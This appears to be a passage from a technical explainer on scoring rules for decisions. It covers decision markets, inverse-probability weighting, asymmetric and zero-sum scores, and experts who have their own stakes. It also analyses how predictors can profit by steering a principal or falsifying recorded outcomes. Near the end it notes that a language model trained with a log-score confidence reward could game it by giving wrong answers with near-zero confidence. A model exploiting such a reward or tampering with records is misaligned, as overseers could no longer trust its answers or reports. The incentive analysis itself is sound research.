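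Inverse-probability weighting avoids this because the principal divides both the trader's score and its predecessor's by the same final probability. In the earlier example, a manager chooses between developer A, trading at 60%, and developer B, trading at 80%, and an expert believes that A's chance is 70%. With weights, the expert expects to gain $(0.7-0.6)^2=0.01$ for correcting A's price, even if the manager is very likely to hire B. Pushing B's price down to 69% would now lower the expert's expected score by $(0.8-0.69)^2\approx0.012$ and bring no benefit.

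For a trader who maximizes its expected payment, the weighted decision market is equivalent to a separate prediction market for each action, so some results about prediction markets also apply to it. Chen and colleagues note that if what traders know about one action is independent of the other actions, prices eventually reflect all their information, as in a single prediction market. They leave open what happens when information about different actions is related, for example when news about energy prices is relevant to both solar and wind.

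### What the principal must know and promise

The principal has to know the exact probability with which it took the action, because it divides the score by that number. The predictor doesn't need to know the probabilities, because its expected payment is the same for any probabilities above zero. It only has to trust that every action has some chance of being taken and that the principal will use the right weight. Chen and colleagues point out that the principal can even set the probabilities after seeing the final forecasts.

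The principal must then follow the random draw, even if the draw picks B and the principal has just learned that A is better. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen and colleagues admit that for a manager hiring a developer this is "simply not credible behavior" and suggest that decision markets may need a more credible mechanism before anyone can use them in practice.

A principal that secretly draws again whenever B comes up is following the max rule again. If the predictor expects this, it can again raise its score with the original lie. An outside party could make the draw in public, which would make cheating harder but would not make B a better choice. In some decisions the worse action is also dangerous, so even a 1% chance of taking it is too much.

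### The cost of small probabilities

The more closely the principal follows the forecasts, the larger the weights become. In the A/B example, the honest predictor's weighted score has a mean of $-0.44$ and a standard deviation of about 2.8, compared with about 0.02 without weights. If the principal reduced the chance of the worse-looking action from 1% to 0.1%, the standard deviation would rise to about 9. Nearly all of this variation comes from the rare cases in which the principal draws B.

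This noise does not change an honest predictor's expected score, but it makes the advantage of honesty hard to detect. After a thousand decisions, the honest predictor's average score still has a standard deviation of about 0.09, as large as the difference in expected score between honesty and the lie. A predictor that learned only from its own scores would need a long record to discover that lying is worse.

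The assumption that the predictor is risk-neutral also matters much more here than with ordinary scores. An honest predictor has a one in 400 chance of losing 56.25 points. If it reported 0.5 for B instead of 0.25, it would lose exactly 25 points whenever the principal drew B, whether B succeeded or failed. An honest report would lose only 18.75 points on average in those draws, but a risk-averse predictor might still prefer the certain loss of 25.

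The principal can take on the predictor's risk by adding one point to the Brier score before dividing by the action's probability. The payment is then never negative, so the predictor cannot lose money. The expected payment rises by one point per action regardless of the report, so the incentives don't change. However, the principal may have to pay up to 100 points if it draws the 1% action.

In a decision market, a principal that lets some action's probability get arbitrarily close to zero has no upper limit on what it might have to pay. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest starting from a budget $b$. The smallest probability the principal can afford for an action is

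$$\max_y \frac{S(f_a,y)-S(f_a^0,y)}{b},$$

where $f_a^0$ is the opening price and $f_a$ the final one. The numerator is the most that the traders together could earn on this action before weighting. The principal gives each action its minimum and adds whatever probability is left to its favorite. This is the best it can do within its budget, because the expected payment to the traders is the same under every rule with full support.

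Suppose the markets for A and B both open at 0.4 and close at 0.5 and 0.25. The traders' largest unweighted gain on B is $0.4^2-0.25^2=0.0975$, which they earn if B fails. With a budget of one point, the principal must choose B with probability at least 9.75%. With ten points, the minimum falls to about 1%. With 0.2 points, the minimum probabilities for A and B add up to more than 1, so the principal can't run the markets within that budget.

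### The same weights in machine learning

Machine learning researchers use this division in *off-policy evaluation*, where they use records of one policy's decisions to estimate how well another policy would perform. For example, a hospital with records from an old rule for choosing treatments might want to know how a new rule would have done. To estimate this by *importance weighting*, the analyst multiplies each recorded result by the probability that the new rule would choose that treatment and divides by the probability that the old rule would choose it.

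The weighted score is the same calculation, with the predictor's score in place of the medical result. It estimates the total score over all the actions from a single draw. It needs the same conditions as the medical estimate, where the old rule must have given some chance to every treatment the new rule might choose, and the analyst must know the old probabilities. Both estimates are noisy because a few rare choices get very large weights.

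Analysts often reduce the noise by capping the weights, at the price of a small bias in the estimate. A principal can't safely borrow this fix, because the predictor can exploit the bias. If the principal in the A/B example caps the weights at 10, the honest report has an expected score of

$$-0.25 + 0.1\times(-0.1875) \approx -0.27,$$

while the lie has one of

$$-0.1875 + 0.1\times(-0.34) \approx -0.22.$$

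Lying pays again. The cap weakens the check on whichever action looks worse, and the predictor decides which one that is.

### Trading shares instead of reporting probabilities

In most real prediction markets, people buy and sell shares instead of stating probabilities. A share in an outcome pays one dollar if that outcome occurs and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a forecast of 30%. An automated market maker sells the shares and raises their price as traders buy them. Every strictly proper scoring rule has a matching price formula that gives traders the same profits as the score would.

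Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, extend this to decisions. Each share names an action and an outcome, and it pays $1/\pi_a$ dollars if the principal takes that action and that outcome occurs. Otherwise it pays nothing. Unlike in Hanson's proposal, traders get no refund for shares in actions that the principal doesn't take. A share in B's success, when B has a 1% chance of being drawn, pays 100 dollars if the principal takes B and B succeeds. To a trader who believes that B succeeds a quarter of the time, the share is worth

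$$0.01\times0.25\times100 = 0.25$$

dollars, the same as in an ordinary prediction market. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that $1/\pi_a$ is the only fixed payout that gives traders the same expected profit as the weighted score for every possible trade.

The expected profits are equal, but the risks fall on different people. In one of their examples, the markets for two actions both open at 50%. A trader raises the first action's predicted chance of success to 88% by buying two shares in its success, and lowers the second's to 27% by buying one share in its failure. Together, the purchases cost about $2.05. If the principal then takes the first action with 99% probability and the second with 1%, the largest possible losses are as follows.

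| Type of market | Trader's largest loss | Principal's largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted log score | 62 | 38 |
| Shares | 2.05 | 98 |

Traders who buy shares can't lose more than they have already paid, so the principal doesn't have to collect debts or ask for a deposit. This is an advantage if the principal wants to attract ordinary traders, but it takes on a risk it can't calculate in advance.

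The risk is especially clear when a trader buys one share in every outcome of the same action. This bundle costs one dollar and leaves the prices unchanged. If the principal has a 1% chance of taking B, a bundle of B shares pays 100 dollars if it does and nothing if it doesn't. The bundle is a fair lottery ticket that carries no information about how B would turn out. Someone who buys a thousand bundles could win 100,000 dollars from the principal. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take over this risk by selling such bundles themselves, probably for a fee. The principal's worst-case loss would then be predictable, so it could follow the forecasts more closely.

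### Subtracting the reward for predictability

Sometimes the principal doesn't know the action probabilities because other people choose the action. For example, a traffic forecaster's report influences which route drivers take, but no one states the probability that they will take Route A. The principal would have to estimate the weights from data, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether this can be done without bias. They propose a remedy that doesn't need weights.

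If the principal could subtract the unavoidable part $p(1-p)$ from the predictor's Brier loss, only the penalty $(p-f)^2$ for misreporting would remain, and the predictor would gain nothing by steering towards predictable actions. The principal doesn't know $p$, but it can estimate the penalty if it sees the same action taken several times under the same forecast.

Suppose there are $n$ observations in total, of which $n_a$ are of action $a$, and let $\hat p_a$ be the share of those $n_a$ that were successes. The predictor's loss is then

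$$\hat D = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{n}\left[(\hat p_a-f_a)^2 - \frac{\hat p_a(1-\hat p_a)}{n_a-1}\right].$$

The first term in the brackets compares the forecast with the observed success rate $\hat p_a$. Its expected value is $(p_a-f_a)^2$ plus $p_a(1-p_a)/n_a$. The extra amount arises because $\hat p_a$ varies by chance, even when the forecast is perfect. The second term has an expected value equal to this extra amount, so subtracting it removes the excess. The predictor's expected loss is therefore the average of $(p_a-f_a)^2$ over the actions, weighted by how often each one is taken, and no longer depends on how predictable the actions are.

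Two observations are enough for this to work. Suppose A succeeds half the time and the principal sees it taken twice.

| Outcomes | Probability | Loss if the forecast is 0.5 | Loss if the forecast is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| One success, one failure | 1/2 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| Two failures | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Expected loss | | 0 | 0.09 |

A single result can be misleading, and the loss can be negative, but the average loss is zero for an honest forecast and $(0.5-0.2)^2$ for the false one. More observations make the estimate less noisy without changing its average. Boeken and colleagues also give a version for continuous quantities such as profits. It compares the observed outcomes with values drawn from the forecast distribution, and corrects for how far the outcomes lie from each other.

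This approach handles the unusual principal from the earlier impossibility proof, which took B only if the predictor reported at most 0.4 for A and at least 0.4 for B. Reporting 0.4 for both used to score better than an honest report because B is easier to predict. It now has an expected loss of $(0.25-0.4)^2=0.0225$, while an honest report has none.

The main restriction is that the principal needs at least two observations of each action taken, under the same forecast and in similar circumstances, because the formula divides by $n_a-1$. A city that forecasts traffic every day may be able to arrange this, but the energy company that makes only one large investment cannot.

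The incentive to be honest about rare actions is also weak. If the principal takes the action with the better forecast 99% of the time, reporting 0.2 for A in the A/B example has an expected loss of only $0.01\times0.09=0.0009$, a hundredth of the penalty under inverse-probability weighting. Leaving the score of a rare action unmultiplied keeps the payments small, but it also keeps the expected penalty for misreporting small.

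Under the max rule, the penalty disappears. If the predictor reports 0.2 for A and is honest about B, the principal always takes B, which succeeds a quarter of the time, as forecast. The lie and the honest report both have an expected loss of zero. The predictor no longer gains by steering the principal to the worse action, but it doesn't lose anything either, so if it even slightly prefers B for reasons outside the score, that could decide which action the principal takes.

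## Paying the predictor for good outcomes

A predictor that earns the Brier score for the chosen action expects as much from a certain failure as from a certain success. The principal can change this by giving it a stake in the result. Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score, which they designed for the max rule, does this in a simple way. If the predictor reports $f$ for the action that the principal takes, it receives $1-(1-f)^2$ after a success and $-f^2$ after a failure. This is the Brier score plus one point for a success:

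$$S(f,y) = y-(f-y)^2.$$

With a belief of $p$, the extra point is worth $p$ on average, so the predictor expects

$$p-(p-f)^2-p(1-p) = p^2-(p-f)^2.$$

An honest predictor's expected score is therefore $p^2$, which rises with the chance of success. The table applies the new score to the A/B example, where A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25.

| Reported for A | Reported for B | Action taken | Expected Brier score | Expected asymmetric score |
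|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.19 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | B | −0.31 | −0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | A | −0.41 | 0.09 |

Steering the principal to B now earns at most 0.0625, a quarter of what honesty earns.

The bonus for a success has to be large enough to make the predictor prefer the better action. With a bonus of $c$ points, an honest predictor expects a score of $cp-p(1-p)$. When success is very unlikely, the unavoidable loss $p(1-p)$ grows almost as fast as $p$, so a bonus below one point doesn't always offset the growth. Suppose the bonus is half a point and the two actions have success chances of 0.2 and 0.1. The predictor expects $0.1-0.16=-0.06$ from the better action and $0.05-0.09=-0.04$ from the worse one, so it again prefers the worse one.

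### Asking for a recommendation

Under the max rule, the principal uses the forecasts for the other actions only to find out which action is best, so it could ask the predictor for a recommendation instead. Chen and colleagues analyse a mechanism in which a single expert recommends an action and predicts its outcome. The principal takes that action and pays the expert according to the prediction and the outcome. In the simplest version, the company promises the expert a percentage of the profit and asks whether to invest in solar or wind. The company can then follow the advice every time, whereas inverse-probability weighting would sometimes require it to choose the worse investment.

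To build a payment that also depends on the prediction, the principal needs a convex function $G$ that gives a higher value to one outcome distribution than to another whenever the principal prefers the first. Putting $G$ into the general recipe for proper scoring rules makes an honest predictor's expected payment equal to the value $G$ gives to the recommended action's distribution. The predictor therefore maximizes its expected payment by recommending the action the principal likes best. It doesn't need to know the principal's preferences, because it can work out its best recommendation from the payment formula.

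For an action that either succeeds or fails, the principal can use $G(f)=f^2$, which gives

$$f^2+2f(y-f) = 2fy-f^2.$$

This is the asymmetric score again, since $y^2=y$ when $y$ is 0 or 1.

Chen and colleagues prove that a payment of this kind exists if and only if some convex function represents the principal's preferences (with a technical condition on its slopes). This excludes a principal who prefers a random mixture of two options to either option alone. An official who must give a grant to one of two equally deserving towns, for example, might think it fairer to toss a coin than to pick one. A convex function can't represent this preference because it can't be higher in the middle than at both ends. A principal who maximizes expected utility always meets the condition, because expected utility is a straight-line function of the probabilities and therefore convex. This includes a principal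 who is cautious about money, as long as the utility of each outcome reflects that caution.

If $G$ is strictly convex, the predictor also has a strict incentive to predict the outcome honestly. The function $f^2$ provides this incentive when there are two outcomes, but with three or more, a principal that maximizes expected utility can't provide it.

### Why the predictor reveals only an average

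*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) shows that if a payment rule always makes it optimal for the predictor to recommend the best action, it can elicit only the expected utility of that action's outcome. Suppose an investment can make nothing, two million or four million, and the company wants the highest expected profit. The proof has three steps.

1. Two investments with the same expected profit must earn an honest predictor the same expected payment. If one of them paid more, the predictor would still prefer it when its expected profit was very slightly lower, and would then recommend the worse investment.

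2. Let $V$ be the expected payment when the expected profit is two million. A certain profit of two million earns $V$, and so does a fair gamble between nothing and four million. A third investment, with a 1/4 chance of nothing, a 1/2 chance of two million and a 1/4 chance of four million, also earns $V$.

3. The third distribution is an equal mixture of the other two. If the predictor reports it, and it is true, the expected payment $V$ is the average of what the same report would earn under the certain profit and under the gamble. Neither can be more than $V$, because honesty earns $V$ in both cases. Both must therefore equal $V$.

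A predictor that is sure of a profit of two million thus loses nothing by reporting a 1/4 chance of no profit, as long as the average it reports is still two million. The company can rely on the reported average but not on the reported risk. This problem doesn't arise when an action either succeeds or fails, since the average is then the probability of success, which determines the whole distribution.

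### Selling shares in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe exactly which payments work. Let $y$ now be the principal's utility from the outcome, and $m$ the predictor's report of its expected value. Apart from some extreme cases, every proper payment has the form

$$S(m,y) = F(m)+F'(m)(y-m),$$

where $F$ is convex and never decreases. The second condition is the important addition to the ordinary recipe. The slope $F'(m)$ is the predictor's stake in the principal's utility, and a predictor with a negative stake would recommend the worst action.

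The formula can be interpreted as a sale of shares to the predictor. Each share pays one dollar per unit of utility the principal obtains, and each additional share costs more than the last. The predictor keeps buying until the next share would cost more than it expects a share to pay, so the number it buys reveals how much utility it expects. Owning the shares also gives it a reason to recommend the best action, since that makes them worth the most.

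Under the asymmetric score, a predictor that reports $f$ is in effect buying $2f$ shares for a total of $f^2$.

| Recommended action | Expected value of a share | Shares bought | Total price | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The price list has to be the same for every action. If the principal sold shares more cheaply after a recommendation of B, the predictor might recommend B to get the discount. If the principal instead gave the predictor a fixed number of shares for free, the predictor would recommend honestly but have no reason to report the expected utility accurately.

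The theory also covers a principal that learns something after asking for advice and before acting. Suppose the energy company will find out whether the government is renewing a subsidy. The predictor recommends one investment in case of renewal and one in case of cancellation, and buys separate shares for each case, which pay only in that case. The company can also elicit the probability of renewal, because the predictor can't influence the government by recommending solar or wind. Let $q_e$ be the reported probability of case $e$, and $m_e$ that probability times the expected utility of the action recommended for it. If the utilities are positive, the simplest payment that elicits both is

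$$q_e+m_e\,y-\tfrac12\sum_{e'}\left(q_{e'}^2+m_{e'}^2\right),$$

where $e$ is the case that occurs.

### Several advisers with shares

Shares can also work with more than one expert. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, the experts start with the same probabilities, and each then learns something privately. Each expert tells the principal what it learned and what it would recommend for every combination of things the others might have learned. The principal uses the others' reports to pick out each expert's recommendation, takes a majority vote among these recommendations, and pays each expert by a share rule. If the others are honest, no expert can gain by lying.

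They also prove a converse. If an expert's private information could support any belief about the actions, every mechanism that makes honesty an equilibrium must pay that expert by a share rule. So no expert may *short-sell*, or take a position that pays off when the project does badly. Suppose a trader sells a share in the principal's project for 0.4, and expects to lose 0.1 if the principal takes A and gain 0.15 if the principal takes B. The trader then wants the principal to take B, even though the trader expects the project to do worse under B.

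Ordinary prediction markets depend on short-selling to correct prices that are too high. In a decision market that subtracts the previous forecast's asymmetric score, a trader who lowers the price from $f_{\text{old}}$ to $f_{\text{new}}$ ends up with $2(f_{\text{new}}-f_{\text{old}})$ shares, a negative number.

The principal also can't pay experts for how much they change its mind. Suppose one expert's evidence moves the company from wind to solar, while another's only confirms its existing choice of solar. If the expected profit from following the advice is the same in both cases, both experts must earn the same expected payment. Even an expert who knows nothing useful may earn money. The only solution Oesterheld and Conitzer see is to set each expert's number of shares in advance, according to what the principal would pay to learn that expert's information.

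There are exceptions when one expert's advice can determine the decision. In one of their examples, the first expert sometimes knows for certain which action is best, and the principal then always follows its advice. The second expert can't affect the decision in those cases, so the principal can safely pay it the Brier score for predicting the outcome.

### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues call a payment equal to the principal's utility a *utility score*. It gives the predictor the same goal as the principal, even if the principal acts partly at random. But under the max rule, the predictor earns the same for every forecast that leads to the best action, so in the A/B example it could report 0.9 for A without being paid less.

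They correct this by adding a small proper score $S'$ for the chosen action:

$$S = U(a,y)+\Delta\cdot S'(f_a,y).$$

Here $U$ is the utility of taking action $a$ and seeing outcome $y$, and both $U$ and $S'$ lie between 0 and 1. The principal must know that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than $\Delta$. The predictor can then gain at most $\Delta$ in accuracy points by steering the principal from the best action to a more predictable one, but it loses more than $\Delta$ in utility. The predictor therefore has a strict incentive to get the best action chosen, and then to forecast its outcome honestly.

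In the A/B example, the gap between the actions is 0.25, so the principal can use a weight of 0.2. Let the utility be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and add one point to the Brier score so that it lies between 0 and 1. An honest predictor expects

$$0.5+0.2\times(1-0.25)=0.65.$$

If it steers the principal to B, it expects at most

$$0.25+0.2\times(1-0.1875)=0.4125.$$

If it gets A chosen but reports 0.9 for it, it expects about 0.62.

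If the only outcomes are success and failure, the principal doesn't need to know the gap. A weight of 1 gives the asymmetric score plus a constant, which works however close the two chances are. The gap matters when there are more outcomes. Suppose an investment can have a utility of 0, 0.5 or 1. Solar has a 0.52 chance of 1 and otherwise gives 0, while wind gives 0.5 for certain, so solar is better by 0.02. Under a Brier score for three outcomes, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, an honest predictor expects a score of about 0.75 for solar and 1 for wind. With a weight of 0.2, the predictor expects a total of 0.67 if the company chooses solar and 0.70 if it chooses wind, so it will steer the company to wind. With a weight of 0.01, it expects 0.5275 from solar and 0.51 from wind, and has no reason to lie.

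Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a principal can't elicit a full distribution, but their proof needs actions that are almost equally good. Boeken and colleagues can elicit one because the gap they assume rules such actions out. The theorem's usefulness depends on whether a principal can know the gap before hearing the forecasts. Boeken and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for a single high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. It would be hard to justify for two similar energy investments. A principal that picks a tiny weight to be safe also makes the penalty for misreporting tiny. With a weight of 0.01, reporting 0.9 for an event with probability 0.5 lowers the predictor's expected score by 0.0016 points.

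### What the principal has to measure

To pay for outcomes, the principal must assign them numerical values. A company can count its profit, but a hospital comparing a treatment that prolongs life with one that relieves pain has to put both benefits on one scale. The predictor has no reason to consider anything these values leave out. For example, a company that pays its adviser a share of first-year profit should expect advice aimed at first-year profit. Inverse-probability weighting avoids this problem because the principal can elicit forecasts of several kinds of outcome and weigh them privately. Competition between predictors also avoids it.

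Forecasts for the untaken actions also remain unchecked. In the A/B example, the predictor can report any number below 0.5 for B without reducing its payment. If A then becomes unavailable, perhaps because a supplier goes bankrupt, the principal has no reliable forecast for B and has to ask again.

Risk aversion does more harm here than in ordinary forecasting because it can change the decision. Suppose an expert gets 1% of the profit and can recommend either a certain profit of \$2 million or a gamble with equal chances of \$4.2 million and nothing. The gamble is better for a company that cares only about average profit, but many people would rather have a certain \$20,000 than toss a coin for \$42,000. Chen and colleagues assume a risk-neutral expert and suggest that this is reasonable when the payment is fairly small.

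A predictor with shares also has a reason to influence the result after the principal has acted. This can be useful, as when an adviser with a share of the profit helps the project succeed. But the predictor's payment depends on the *recorded* result. Under the asymmetric score, a predictor that reported 0.5 gains a full point if someone records a failure as a success. One that controls the records can report 1 for any action and earn one point for certain. Its score then no longer depends on whether A is better than B, and if the results of B are easier to falsify, it will recommend B.

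The Brier score also rewards tampering, since a predictor can improve its score by making the record match its forecast. But this works just as well when the forecast is failure, so the predictor has no general reason to make results look better than they are. Rewarding it for good outcomes gives it such a reason, and the principal can then trust its records least when they show that the advice worked.

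### Predictors with their own interest in the decision

So far, the predictor's only stake has been the payment. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers experts who already care about the decision. For example, a mayor is deciding whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents it.

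Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 30%, and the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is at least 40%. The rental is worth 0.1 points to the forecaster. Under the Brier score, an honest report has an expected score of $-0.21$. Reporting 40% lowers the expected score to $-0.22$ but adds the 0.1 points, for a total of $-0.12$. The forecaster therefore exaggerates the chance of rain.

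Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus its benefit from the decision. If the mayor deducts 0.1 points whenever she rents the hall, the exaggeration earns $-0.22$ in total and honesty earns $-0.21$. Boutilier proves that every proper *compensation rule* has this form. The mayor doesn't have to reveal the 40% threshold in advance, because the forecaster only needs to know that she will deduct its benefit, whatever she decides.

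The deduction can make the forecaster unwilling to take part. If it expects the mayor to rent the hall without any forecast, it can stay silent and keep its 0.1 points. To prevent this, the mayor has to ensure that an honest forecaster expects at least 0.1 points in total, whatever it believes. With the Brier score she can do this by adding 0.35 points to every payment, since an honest forecaster's expected score is never below $-0.25$. A rule with smaller payments gives the forecaster 0.1 points if she chooses the park and nothing if she rents the hall. This makes the forecaster indifferent to the decision, but gives it no reason to be accurate. Boutilier concludes that a principal should look for experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are close to its own, unless it can order them to give a forecast, as a manager can.

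The mayor must also know how much the forecaster benefits. If she knows each possible benefit only to within a range of width $\delta$, the forecaster can gain up to $2\delta$ by misreporting. If she always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle, the maximum gain falls to $\delta$. Misreporting also lowers the forecaster's accuracy score, so its report will stay close to its belief. With the Brier score and a range of 0.01, the report can differ from the belief by at most 0.1. A misreport this small can change the decision only if the forecaster's belief is close to the threshold, where the mayor hardly cares which option she picks.

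Boutilier assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event, which is true of rain but not of an investment's profit. When the decision does affect the event, his deduction still helps if the principal combines it with a payment that works for decisions. For example, if an expert owns shares in the wind company, the energy company can pay her the asymmetric score minus whatever she gains from its choice. She is left with only the asymmetric score, as long as the energy company knows what her shares are worth to her.

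### Comparison with reward in reinforcement learning

The ordinary reward in reinforcement learning is the utility score without a forecast, or a fixed number of free shares. It encourages good actions but gives the program no incentive to predict how likely they are to succeed.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a reward for accurate confidence when training language models. The model answers a question and states its confidence $q$ that the answer is correct. Its reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ if the answer is correct and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. This is Othman and Sandholm's asymmetric score, with answers in place of actions. A model that maximizes its expected reward gives the answer it considers most likely correct and states its true confidence in it.

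The log score can't replace the Brier score in this formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model could then avoid the penalty for inaccurate confidence by giving wrong answers with a confidence near zero. Suppose the best available answer has a 0.5 chance of being correct. With one point for correctness plus the log score, the expected reward is $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ for this answer and 0 for a known wrong answer given with zero confidence. With the Brier score, the expected rewards are 0.25 and 0. *Beyond Binary Rewards* notes that other bounded proper scores also work under a suitable condition. No finite bonus for correctness is enough for the log score, because when the chance of being correct is small enough, the expected log loss exceeds the expected bonus even if the model reports its confidence accurately.

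A principal that pays for outcomes and always follows the advice also never explores. If the learner wrongly believes B is the worse action, it can keep recommending A indefinitely without the learner or the principal discovering the mistake.

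## Scoring predictors against each other

Rewarding good outcomes only works if the principal can assign a numerical value to every outcome. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, avoids this requirement by keeping an ordinary accuracy score and adding a second predictor. The principal asks both predictors about every action, takes one action, and rewards each predictor with its own score minus the other's. Boeken and colleagues mention this as another way around their impossibility theorem, which assumes a single predictor.

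The published version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit deciding which patients get extra care. Patients of one type have a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. Their deaths are easier to predict without the extra care, so a single predictor expects a better Brier score ($-0.09$ instead of $-0.16$) if the hospital withholds it. The predictor can cause this by forecasting a chance of death above 90% with extra care, and that forecast is never tested because the hospital then withholds the care.

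Now suppose a second predictor honestly reports 20%, and the hospital acts on the more hopeful forecast and gives the patients the extra care. If the first predictor reported 95%, its forecast is off by 0.75, and it loses 0.5625 points to the second on average.

### The score and the decision rule

Suppose $n$ predictors report at the same time and the principal takes action $a$. Predictor $i$ then receives

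$$S_i = s(f_{i,a},y)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(f_{j,a},y),$$

where $f_{i,a}$ is its forecast for that action and $s$ is a symmetric, strictly proper score such as the Brier score. The payments always add up to zero, so this is a *zero-sum score*. With two predictors and the Brier score, the first one expects

$$(p-f_2)^2-(p-f_1)^2.$$

The unavoidable loss $p(1-p)$ has cancelled. A predictable action raises both predictors' Brier scores by the same amount, so neither gains by steering the principal towards it.

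The same loss cancels in a decision market, but a trader there can still profit from lying because it is scored against an earlier price that nobody can now correct. Under the zero-sum score, a predictor is instead scored against a rival who chooses its own report at the same time and loses points if it is wrong. Hudson has also found that a decision market works if the principal pairs off the traders, but wonders why anyone would then run a market instead of asking the experts directly.

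The principal handles conflicting reports with the *optimistic-max rule*. It judges each action by the most favorable forecast any predictor gives it, and takes the action that looks best. If one predictor gives action A a 0.5 chance of success and the other gives it 0.2, the principal judges A as if the chance were 0.5.

In the A/B example, where A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25, some possible pairs of reports work out as follows.

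| First predictor (A, B) | Second predictor (A, B) | Action taken | First predictor's expected score | Second predictor's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.25 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.25 | A | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.25 | B | −0.1225 | 0.1225 |

In the second row, both predictors tell the lie that worked for a single predictor. The lie no longer earns them anything, and either can gain 0.09 by telling the truth about A, as in the third row. In the last row, the first predictor inflates its prediction for B to 0.6. The principal takes B, but the first predictor loses points to its honest rival.

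Two honest predictors who know the same things make identical forecasts, so they always score zero. Honesty therefore carries no risk for them, whereas an honest predictor could lose 56.25 points under inverse-probability weighting. Abandoning a shared lie does carry some risk. If both predictors report 0.2 for A and one switches to 0.5, it gains 0.39 points when A succeeds and loses 0.21 when A fails. A very cautious predictor might keep reporting 0.2 to avoid that loss.

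### Why every equilibrium selects the best action

Hudson's main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. It concerns *equilibria*, sets of reports in which no predictor can raise its expected score by changing only its own report. If at least two predictors are scored with the zero-sum score and the principal uses the optimistic-max rule, then in every equilibrium the principal takes the best action and every predictor reports honestly about that action. The A/B example is enough to show how the proof works.

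1. Every predictor expects exactly zero in equilibrium. An honest predictor can't expect less than zero, whichever action the principal takes, because no rival's forecast can beat the truth. So no predictor will settle for a negative expected score. Since the scores add up to zero, no predictor can have a positive one either.

2. No forecast for any action is above 0.5, the true chance for A. Suppose one were. The principal would then take some action because a predictor had given it a forecast above 0.5, which must be an exaggeration. Another predictor could report the truth about that action without changing the decision, because the principal would still go by the exaggerated forecast. It would then expect a positive score, and by the first step it had expected zero before, so the reports were not in equilibrium.

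3. No forecast for A is below 0.5. Suppose one were. Another predictor could make sure that its own forecast for A is 0.5. No forecast for B is higher, by the second step, so the principal would take A. The predictor that was right about A would expect a positive score, which again rules out an equilibrium.

All forecasts for A are therefore 0.5, no other action looks better, and the principal takes A. Honest reporting by everyone is also an equilibrium, because a predictor that deviates alone can't expect to beat rivals that are all accurate.

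The second and third steps both rely on the principal's optimism. If an exaggerated forecast drives the decision, an honest rival can't reverse it by disagreeing, so the rival can tell the truth and earn the better score. If every predictor understates the value of the best action, one honest forecast is enough to get the principal to take it.

### Forecasts for the actions not taken

Under the theorem, the predictors have no incentive to lie about B, but they also aren't penalized for a lie that doesn't change the decision.

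Hudson points out that a rival predictor can punish a large enough lie about an untaken action. The rival exaggerates that action's chance of success just enough to make the principal take it, and wins if its own error is smaller than the other predictor's. In the A/B example, the rival would have to report slightly more than 0.5 for B, an error of just over 0.25. Under the Brier score, it wins only if the other predictor is off by more than that, so any forecast for B between 0 and 0.5 is possible in equilibrium. If B's true chance were 0.45, the rival would need to exaggerate by only about 0.05, and only forecasts between 0.4 and 0.5 would be possible. The principal can therefore trust the forecasts for actions that are nearly as good as the best one, but learns little about the bad ones.

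The choice of score also matters. The log score penalizes misplaced certainty so heavily that a rival in the original example could exploit any forecast for B below about 0.08.

A principal that wants honest forecasts for every action can use a *disagreement-seeking rule*. If the predictors disagree about any action, it takes one of the actions they disagree about. Otherwise it takes the action with the best forecast. Suppose both predictors are honest about A but report 0.1 for B. If one of them switches to the true value of 0.25, the principal takes B and the honest predictor gains 0.0225. Any lie the predictors share gives one of them a reason to report the truth instead, and a lie told by only one leads the principal to test that action by taking it. Hudson proves that the only equilibrium is for all predictors to be honest about every action. They then agree, so the principal takes the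 best action with certainty.

This is consistent with the earlier result that a deterministic rule can't make honesty about untaken actions strictly best. The proof of that result compared two honest predictors who disagreed about an action the principal would never take. Here, the disagreement makes the principal take the action.

The rule fails when the predictors make even small errors. If they agree exactly about A but report 0.250 and 0.251 for B, the principal takes B, even though B is half as likely to succeed. With small errors in every forecast, the principal's choice doesn't depend on which action is better. The optimistic-max rule is much more robust, because small errors usually lead, at worst, to an action almost as good as the best. Hudson also shows that principals can get honest forecasts for more actions by choosing at random among the acceptable ones.

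### Averaging conflicting reports

The optimistic-max rule can be hard to follow when the predictors actually disagree. If one gives an operation a 90% chance of success and the other gives it 5%, the hospital has to ignore the second forecast. Hudson concedes that a principal may be unwilling to discard half the information it receives.

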